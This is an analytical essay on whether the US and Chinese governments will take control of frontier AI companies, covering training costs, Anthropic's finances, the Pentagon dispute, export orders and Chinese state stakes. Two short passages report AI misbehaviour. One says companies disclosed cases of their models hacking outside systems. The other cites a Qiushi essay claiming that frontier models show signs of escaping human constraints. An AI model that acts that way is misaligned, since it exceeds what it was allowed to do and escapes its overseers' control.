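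Whether catching up is profitable depends on how fast the market is growing. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a year-old frontier model keeps about 4% of its revenue share. In a market that wasn't growing, a follower would spend 17% of the original cost to compete for only 4% of the original revenue. But OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year, so models still on sale after a year had lost only about 8% of their revenue in dollars. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, those models would have lost 67 to 78%. Even then, a follower would spend 17% of the original cost to compete for 22 to 33% of the original revenue, though it would have to share that revenue with the original model. Followers, many of them open-weight developers, can keep going as long as the market keeps booming.

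On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited algorithmic progress. The disclosure adds support to the argument about falling costs. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the count includes post-training. A commenter there added that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

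Kaplan's ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is surprisingly low. Korinek and Vipra report that leading labs had increased their training compute 4.1-fold each year for 15 years. Belfield puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so on that trend a training run would reach about 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> by 2026, or 14 times the ceiling. GPT-4 cost an estimated $79 million to train. At the same cost per operation, a run at the ceiling would cost about $400 million, and less on newer chips, while Anthropic spent 14 times that amount on compute in one quarter.

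Some of the progress came from post-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

Kaplan's statement weakens the case that training will become too expensive for companies. Its effect on concentration is harder to judge. Cheaper training lets more companies compete, but only if they know how to cut the cost. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan also still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need it to find better algorithms and to serve their customers.

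### Could AI become too expensive for private investors?

Belfield wrote in 2024 that frontier training runs would soon cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, leaving them to the richest companies and states. He projected that a run in 2030 would use 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, in a data centre that draws as much power as a city of a million people. Some argue that if costs keep rising like this, at some point only governments will be able to pay.

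Anthropic's share offering is the best test so far. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company went public on 19 November 2026 and sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the base offering. The sale raised about $81 billion, more than twice Anderson-Samways and Delaney's $30 billion threshold for a megaproject and about 25 times what the federal government spent on non-defence AI research in 2025. Anthropic already had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, after raising $65 billion privately in May.

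The buyers got little control in return. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. The buyers invested anyway, but a government that paid on this scale would surely want more say in how the company works.

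One sale shows investor demand only at one moment. At the offer price the company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, below the $1.8 to $2 trillion that Tully had reported was expected. The shares fell below $83 within a week, and by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune. A company that plans to raise money repeatedly needs investors to stay interested through swings like these.

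Private money would eventually run out if spending kept tripling without revenue to match. In the second quarter, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of about $22 billion a year. Three more years of tripling would take that to $600 billion, more than the four largest cloud companies together are forecast to spend in 2026. A government would struggle with that bill too. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders put the whole federal research budget at about $200 billion. If costs reached $600 billion, everyone would most likely slow down. Cost would lead a state to take over only if the bill were more than investors would pay but no more than taxpayers would, and that range may be narrow.

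### What if the companies fail to make money?

Schneier and Sanders predict the opposite. In August 2026 they argued that frontier models lose their value within months, that the best ones are nearly interchangeable, and that Chinese and open-source competitors give similar models away. They predict that OpenAI and Anthropic will collapse if investors conclude that selling these models isn't profitable, and they want the government to take over both companies.

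The evidence on depreciation supports them, but Anthropic's accounts, published two months later, are harder to fit with their pessimism. The company reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of it was a change in the accounting value of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Adjusted operating income was $1.62 billion, excluding the cost of paying staff in shares. After paying for equipment, the company generated $3.45 billion in cash from its operations. Revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

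The danger for Anthropic is how much it has promised to pay for compute. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts, and Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. Parekh's figure is $895 billion, which may include other deals. The $441 billion alone would cover nearly twenty years of compute at the second quarter's rate of spending, and Anthropic's cash would cover less than half of it, even with all the proceeds of the share sale. If a price war pushed p towards c, Anthropic would still owe these payments while its revenue fell. OpenAI looks more exposed, since Radar Digital reports that it expects to burn $45 billion in cash.

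One of the leading companies could well fail, but private leadership could survive that. Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for their models out of much larger businesses, and struggling labs have usually ended up inside companies of this kind. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid the startup $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google with Character.ai. OpenAI and Anthropic are far too big to absorb so quietly, and competition authorities might object. Still, a buyer with its own cloud business would want their researchers, customers and data centres, and could act sooner than Congress. Losses would end private leadership only if the big technology companies gave up on frontier models too.

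## Will the US government take control of the leading AI companies?

The US government can take some control of an AI company's models without owning the company, even if the company is profitable. In 2026 it barred one leading developer from defence work, ordered it to keep foreigners away from its two strongest models, and persuaded another developer to limit a launch, all without buying a share in either company.

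Government control of AI companies can be divided into five levels, from weakest to strongest. At the first, companies report on their models or let officials test them. At the second, a company needs government approval before it releases a model. At the third, the armed forces and intelligence agencies build the models into their operations and influence the terms of supply. At the fourth, the government owns some of the company's shares, and at the fifth it owns the whole company. A government can skip levels or combine several.

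| Rung | What the government gains | Main legal tools | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing | Early knowledge of what a model can do | Voluntary agreements, Executive Order 14409 | Companies can decline |
| Conditional release | Power to delay or block a launch | Export controls, informal requests | No law sets up a licensing system for AI models |
| Operational integration | Models inside military and intelligence systems | Procurement contracts, exclusion of risky suppliers, the Defense Production Act | Companies can refuse contracts, and exclusion needs a security reason |
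| Equity stake | A share of profits, perhaps some votes | Negotiated purchase or gift | A small stake gives little say |
| Ownership | All five decisions | Act of Congress, agreed purchase, rescue of a failing company | Compensation, and the need for Congress |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. This works well for goods a company already sells. It is much less clear that a president could use the act to demand an AI model without its developer's usual limits on use, or to make the developer train a different model. The act also leaves the company privately owned.

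A formal licensing system would probably need a new law. A contributor to Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the courts would quickly block a permit requirement that no law authorizes. The Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a vague law. If judges treat AI software or its outputs as speech, the First Amendment would also require a licensing system to provide clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court.

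Outright seizure is harder still. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped him because Congress had not authorised it. Even with Congress's approval, the government would have to pay fair compensation under the Fifth Amendment. For OpenAI and Anthropic together, that would cost more than ten times the annual federal research budget at their current valuations.

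### Why the government may not need ownership

In 2024 a group of AI governance researchers argued that the US government would influence the leading AI companies through "soft nationalization", adding targeted measures as its worries grew and taking over whole companies only as a last resort. They reasoned that the government would want this influence because private American companies lead in AI, the technology will affect military power, and Washington has treated technological superiority as a security need for decades. But it would want only certain kinds of influence, such as keeping models away from rivals and using the best ones for cyber defence, and it has no particular need to run a consumer chatbot. Targeted measures could meet the security need with fewer drawbacks than ownership.

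The researchers listed thirteen groups of measures under management, operations, security and finance. These include limits on customers, rules about which staff may work on a project, and government shareholdings. The case against full nationalization was mostly practical. For example, Google's AI lab is closely integrated with the rest of Google, and Nvidia alone, which makes most of the chips, was worth $3 trillion at the time.

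One critic replied that these obstacles matter only while officials regard AI as a normal technology, and that a government convinced superintelligence was coming would find the money and pass the laws. The researchers accepted that the process might end in full nationalization, but thought officials could take several years to become that worried and would try the lesser measures in the meantime.

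I would add a caveat that applies to the whole idea: it is hard to refute.

Almost any regulation of AI companies can count as a step towards soft nationalization, so it is more useful to ask which of the five decisions each step affects.

### The dispute over military use

Anthropic worked closely with the military before the two fell out. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a version of Claude for national security work in March 2025. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

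These limits were only written terms. Once Anthropic has delivered a model for the department's systems, it can't read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The department and its contractors were already running the model themselves, and the dispute was about the terms of use.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told officials to put similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

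On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

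Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Defense Department made the formal designation on 3 March.

Anthropic sued on 9 March under two separate laws, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. The case in the California district court concerned a procurement law that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an adversary might sabotage them. The law doesn't let the department ban a company from the rest of government, or stop defence contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work. On 27 August the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic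 for its public criticism. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September a panel ruled 2–1 that Hegseth had complied with the act and the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

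The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. If the ruling stands, a company that bargains hard over terms of use could lose its defence business.

The department never got the terms it wanted from Anthropic, but it may have had more effect on Anthropic's competitors. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the break, according to the Center for American Progress. The blacklisting could also have affected who pays, the first of the five decisions. Anthropic told the court it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts,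 though its rapid revenue growth in the same months suggests it could bear the damage. Anthropic kept control of training, the weights and public release.

The government was also divided. On 4 March, after the designation, a senior defence official emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on a contract. By mid-April White House officials were discussing collaboration on Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were reportedly starting to use it. One part of the government was banning a supplier while others were asking it for help, which does not fit the soft nationalization argument's picture of a government that picks measures to suit its security needs.

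### An executive order, an export ban and a limited launch

Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, also changed the administration's policy on testing. It was very good at finding software weaknesses, and Anthropic briefed officials on it before the announcement on 7 April. In early May the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements. An early draft of an executive order would have required 90 days of testing, but the White House scrapped it in May, according to The Next Web.

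Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence.

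The order therefore put the government on the lowest rung, with some influence over who gets early access. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned Congress that a voluntary system would leave gaps if major developers stayed out, if officials defined covered models narrowly, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. It also said that storing sensitive details about models on federal computer systems would make those systems a target. On 5 June Trump signed a separate memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, a step that belongs on the third rung.

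On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department went much further and barred foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its order took both models offline, and gave the government a say over release and terms of use until general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The legal basis was weak. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if the person is in the United States. A contributor to the Harvard Law Review blog calls applying this rule to a hosted model strained. Users have at most potential access to answers the model hasn't produced yet, and the Commerce Department's export office has said that potential access is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models' weights on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would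 have done so.

In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a critic described the result of the order as "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because officials acted after the launch and had no agreed tests or thresholds. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, thought the order might preview how the administration would regulate AI in practice.

Two weeks later, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared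 a broad launch.

This episode was less dramatic than Anthropic's but may be a better guide to where policy is heading. The government influenced the release decision before the public had the model, and it only had to ask. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased officials, so it is hard to know how voluntary its agreement was.

The administration finished its framework for the voluntary reviews in early August and showed it to selected companies on 4 August, but didn't publish it. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither phrase clearly. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release. Open models are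 exempt, although Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that officials were considering whether to include them.

The tests and the threshold for covered models are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House still refuses to release it, The Next Web reported. Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit group, requested records under the Freedom of Information Act and had gone to court by September. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

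Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's analysis, which argues that these steps add up to a licensing system without any law behind it. The strongest evidence for this is the approval of GPT-5.6, because the company waited for the government to agree before launching the model, as it would under a licence. But two cases in one month don't establish a permanent system, and no company has publicly tested what happens if it refuses a request. Companies have since released stronger models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, but because of the secrecy, outsiders can't easily tell what part the government played.

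The government seems to have reached the second rung for closed models, at least when it is worried enough to use its power. There is no public evidence that it has gained a say over training.

### Shares and rescues

On 5 June, Trump raised the idea of the government taking shares in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Under a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund", OpenAI would donate shares to the government. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing critic of big companies, wanted to go further. On 22 June, Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026) reported that Trump was still interested and was presenting the idea as a way to enrich the American people.

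In early July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested that all the leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to an American sovereign fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A few days later, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not joined the proposal. The government does not appear to have taken a stake in any of the three companies since.

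A 5% stake would be valuable but would give the government little control. At the price of its share offering, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $75 billion. But those shares would carry only about 2.5% of the ordinary votes, because the founders' special share carries 50.1%. Donated shares also wouldn't help pay for the company's work, so none of the five decisions would pass to the government.

The government's control over a company depends more on the rights attached to its shares than on how many it holds. In 2025 the US government took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel without a seat on the board. That year it also obtained a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives the president a veto over some of the company's decisions. A golden share in an AI company could include a veto over releases, and would give the government more control than a 5% stake.

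Even a small stake could influence officials, though. If the government owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, it would profit from approving OpenAI's models quickly and holding up Anthropic's. Altman's suggestion that every leading company contribute would reduce this problem, but the government would still have a reason to favor those companies over smaller competitors.

Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders reserve nationalization for companies that fail in the market. Failure would remove two of the main obstacles, since the companies would be cheap and their owners might welcome a buyer. During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the government took about 80% of the insurer AIG and about 60% of General Motors because their collapse would have hurt the wider economy, and it sold both holdings when it could. A government that rescued an AI lab for the same reason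 might not want to keep it, so a rescue may not lead to the permanent public ownership that some people hope for.

### Would a takeover work?

Critics of a takeover worry that officials who ran a leading lab could influence what a widely used AI system tells people and decide who gets the best models first. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election, but not the Democratic one. The August ruling in California makes this fear more credible, because the judge found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them.

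The same ruling also weakens the argument against ownership, because officials did this to a company they didn't own. The Republican committee example also concerns private companies, since the unpublished framework applies to them. A public lab created by Congress could at least have a published budget, inspectors and hearings. Ownership would still give officials a power they don't have now, to change a model's training and so its answers. How much this matters depends on whether Congress and the courts can supervise a secretive project, and their record on intelligence agencies gives some reason to doubt that they can.

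Another objection is that the government might take over a company and lose what makes it valuable. Much of a lab's skill is tacit knowledge that researchers learn on the job and never fully write down, such as which experiments are worth running and what to do when a training run goes wrong. If many of them left after a takeover, the government would own the data centres and models but would struggle to produce the next model.

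The weights alone would have little lasting value to the government. Anthropic told the California court that developers train a new model to replace an old one rather than updating it like ordinary software. Frontier models lose their value quickly, so a seized model would probably fall behind within months. Researchers might well leave if the government took over. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, against the government. Security rules could also drive people out. The June export order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and a secret military project would probably have stricter rules.

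The government might still be able to keep researchers after a takeover. Those who left would need enormous amounts of compute to continue their work elsewhere, and the government could make it difficult for them to work abroad. It could also leave the managers and pay alone, as it largely did at General Motors. But the less it interferes in order to keep people, the less control it gains over training and release, which was the reason for the takeover.

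The most important reply is that AI may make tacit knowledge less important. If models do a growing share of the research, as Anthropic's share prospectus suggests, a lab depends less on particular people, and whoever holds the models holds much of its research ability. Tacit knowledge may therefore protect private companies from a takeover well today but poorly in a few years. A takeover would then become more practical at about the time when officials were most alarmed by what the models could do.

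### What could trigger a harder turn

Mythos is the clearest example so far of a capability shock, in which a new model turns out to have an alarming ability. Within eight weeks of Anthropic announcing it, an administration that had promised to free AI companies from regulation signed an order on reviewing their models. A model that helped to design biological weapons could have a much larger effect on policy.

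The soft nationalization paper explores this with invented scenarios. In one, set in 2027, foreign governments lure away hundreds of top American researchers with huge salaries, and the US government responds with fairly light measures. In another, US intelligence agencies learn in 2029 that China has made a breakthrough in swarms of armed drones, and the government draws the AI labs into the defence industry. Full nationalization happens only in a scenario set in 2035, when a biotech startup's AI can design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government takes over the startup and bans similar private research. Because the startup is small, the scenario doesn't cover what the government would do with a company worth a trillion dollars.

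Accidents could push Congress to act. In the summer of 2026, companies disclosed several cases in which their models had hacked outside systems. The Center for American Progress mentions these cases in its call for legislation and describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote to overrule him. Such a law would put the government firmly on the second rung, but with more safeguards than there are now.

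Military dependence could lead to the third rung or higher. In February Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but still banned Anthropic, because he had other suppliers. Even so, the department gave itself six months to remove Claude from its systems. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation, partly because it didn't want to manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology" during an active military conflict. Judges may be just as reluctant to intervene if the department compels a company to supply a model.

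Competition between the labs therefore protects them from a government takeover. While several companies have models of similar quality, officials can punish one and buy from another. If one company pulled far ahead, banning it would deprive the military of the best model, and officials would be much more tempted to use the Defense Production Act or take a controlling stake.

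## Will China build advanced AI through the state or through companies?

In 2026, the US government improvised ways to control its leading AI companies, but the Chinese government already had most of the powers it would need. So far it has steered private companies without taking them over. Companies will probably keep building China's best models, while officials gain more say over who invests in the companies, where their staff travel and which models leave the country.

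### Control without ownership

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. The rules don't apply to models that companies use only in-house. Registration therefore gives officials a say over release inside China but very little over training.

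The state is also a customer and a supplier. According to The Cairo Review, SASAC, which manages the central government's companies, is pushing them to invest more in compute. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 covers government purchases of computing services, compute leasing and the evaluation of models. This gives a private developer that is short of chips a good reason to work on what officials want, even if nobody orders it to.

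On 3 November 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said it would use a "new whole-nation system" to make breakthroughs in key technologies, as National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (2026) reported. The phrase suggests state mobilisation, but the agency also promised to help companies lead national research projects, and it has published a list of 136 flagship projects in which companies can try out new technology.

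Communist Party influence is harder to trace. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate party organisations, but officials' informal guidance rarely becomes public. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study based on company filings, counted seven party members among 52 leading figures in Chinese AI in early 2025. The seven were officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive.

Officials can also badly harm a company without owning any of it. After Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in 2020, the government cancelled the $37 billion share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and fined Alibaba $2.75 billion, according to War on the Rocks, though both companies stayed in private hands.

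### Moonshot and its shareholders

Government bodies indirectly own part of Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models. WireScreen found thirteen direct shareholders in its Chinese operating company, none of them a government body. The founder, Yang Zhilin, held 51.8%. But some of the other shareholders were funds, and through them 18 government bodies held a combined 18.1%. The national pension fund had the largest stake, 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau with 2.7%.

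These figures are a better guide to who invested than to who has power. If a city owns half of a fund that owns 10% of a company, the city's indirect stake is 5%, but the fund's manager normally casts the votes. Yang could outvote all 18 bodies even if they voted together. The filings also omit any holding company abroad, where foreign investors in Chinese start-ups usually hold their shares.

State-owned enterprises have invested too. Cheng (2026) reported in May that China Mobile, the state telecoms company, had become a shareholder, along with state-backed funds from Beijing and Shanghai. WireScreen counts state enterprises separately, at 4.5%.

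These stakes probably matter less than Moonshot's need for official permission and for computing capacity, which ran short in July. China Mobile runs large data centres, but owning shares doesn't oblige it to supply computing power. Moonshot is reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong and may dismantle its foreign holding structure first. Regulators have been pressing companies to dismantle such structures, and Moonshot's rival StepFun did so in April. In September the internet regulator was checking whether Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). No public evidence suggests that officials decide what Moonshot trains, but they can make it much harder for the company to raise money, list its shares or launch a product.

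The Chinese state owns very little of DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, has an 81.6% economic interest. In a funding round in June, commercial investors such as Tencent reportedly accepted shares without votes and agreed not to sell for five years. A national AI fund holds 0.28% and is reportedly the only outside investor with votes. It has too few votes to block anything by itself, so its stake may be valuable for the access it gives to the company. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* argues that the state wants to coordinate DeepSeek's products more closely with the rest of the Chinese AI supply chain.

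### Does the state need to own the labs?

The Cairo Review argues that nationalization would give the government little that it can't already get, and could do it a great deal of harm. The leading labs depend on young researchers, open research networks and commercial customers. A nationalized lab that lost its best people and had to report to a bureaucracy could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. Chinese policy documents on reforming pay and attracting talent suggest that officials share this worry.

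The government's recent treatment of researchers fits the argument less well. Since early 2026 it has required leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before they travel abroad. By late September the rules also covered some executives' spouses and children, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by InternetUA. China previously had such rules for nuclear scientists, university researchers and employees of state enterprises, according to iNews24's *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화* (2026). The Bloomberg report suggested that the rules could push ambitious specialists to leave early in their careers. Officials seem willing to take that risk, so fear of losing talent may restrain them less than the argument assumes.

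That fear could also fade if AI research is automated, because labs would then depend less on particular people, as they would in the United States. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

Some American analysts think Chinese labs are already national in all but name. They can point to the travel rules, the state investors and the NDRC's order in April that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. In June the US Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies.

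The evidence that companies are in charge is mostly about who makes decisions inside them. Founders keep control of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Tencent has invested in all five of the leading start-ups while building models that compete with theirs, which does not fit well with a single national project. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has engineers working inside the NSA. This is only weak evidence that the labs are not involved, because much Chinese military work is secret, but the American list is also an accusation by a rival government.

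"National in all but name" is a reasonable description of how the state treats these companies' staff and foreign investors, but not of how the companies train models. There is no public sign that the government decides when a leading Chinese company trains a model, or that it acquires the result.

### New limits in 2026

In early June, after the Manus order, the government introduced tighter controls on overseas deals involving Chinese technology, data and investors. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that commerce ministry officials had since met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including open-weight ones. They also discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. They had not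 settled the scope, and the limits might apply only to future models.

Such limits could resemble those proposed in May at a roundtable of Chinese legal experts. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced models would face a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay inside China or remain unpublished.

Chinese companies have kept publishing model weights since the July meetings became public. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and DeepSeek released V4 Pro in August, both with open weights, according to Zhou Li (2026) in *从技术变革到全球治理*. President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, interprets this to mean that the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

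China has moved faster on rules for people. New travel regulations that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on anyone officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders relax control when they feel technologically behind and reassert it when they feel strong. The new limits came as Chinese models were catching up, which fits this cycle. But officials were also deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which under the same theory should have led them to relax control. Because the theory can explain either outcome, it isn't much help in forecasting what they will do next.

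### A new law and a warning in *Qiushi*

At its November briefing the NDRC also said it would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. China has many AI regulations but no single national law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The agency promised test zones where companies can experiment under lighter rules, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. It wants companies to disclose safety risks and report incidents themselves. The industry ministry had already counted nearly 200 key AI standards by August, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026).

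Standards for the whole life cycle could give officials more influence over training, which registration barely covers. Otherwise the plan is to regulate companies, and the reported parts of the briefing mention no state project to build a frontier model.

Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much more alarming essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also wrote that AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in its abilities, and could threaten human survival. In September, by contrast, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) had described China as dismissing similar American warnings as "fearmongering".

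The essay may be only the journal's own view, as jacquesthibs notes. It is about international governance, and it recommends red lines, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, along with room for industry to experiment. It doesn't call for slower development or suggest taking over labs. It still matters for forecasts, because leaders who believed its warning might decide that companies shouldn't control such systems.

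### What would bring harder control

The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which the government might consider stronger measures. None had been fully met by December 2026, as far as public evidence shows.

| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| One company becomes indispensable and resists officials, especially on military or security matters | Several companies have strong models, and none is publicly known to have refused |
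| A model causes a serious safety or political incident | *Qiushi* describes AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems, but names no model |
| War, a crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten access to compute | No war, but American export controls continue |
| American labs cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on companies whose aims differ from the state's | Mythos has alarmed officials |
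| Companies escape control through foreign data centres, cloud services or investors | Officials have tightened rules on foreign deals and pressed companies to give up foreign holding structures |

The fourth condition looks the most likely to be met. Chinese officials fear that Washington could use Mythos against China, and Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity firm 360, has said that China needs its own version. But private companies may be able to supply one. According to Zhou Li, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a CyberGym test of finding software flaws, ahead of both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. One test doesn't show that the models are equally capable, but a government that can get this ability from a private company has less reason to develop it itself.

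Even if one of the conditions were met, the Cairo Review expects officials to start with measures such as stricter licensing, compulsory government access, control over who gets compute, and limits on foreign use. It expects formal nationalization only if these measures failed and one company had become both essential and unmanageable.

### How each country reads the other

China and the United States could both end up with state projects that neither originally wanted. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see Anthropic's engineers at the NSA and the Pentagon's dispute with the company as proof that Washington will put national security ahead of a private lab's own limits. If they conclude that American labs already belong to a military programme, relying on private companies at home would look dangerous, and Beijing would tighten its control of Chinese labs. American analysts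 would take this as evidence that those labs are arms of the state, which would strengthen the case for a government project in Washington.

The events of 2026 support parts of this account. The talks on foreign access to Chinese models took place within weeks of the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* (Hsiao, 2026) described the possible limits as mirroring American ones. But the travel approvals for AI staff began before Anthropic had announced Mythos, and the April order on Manus concerned a purchase by an American company. China would probably have introduced some of these controls whatever the US government did.

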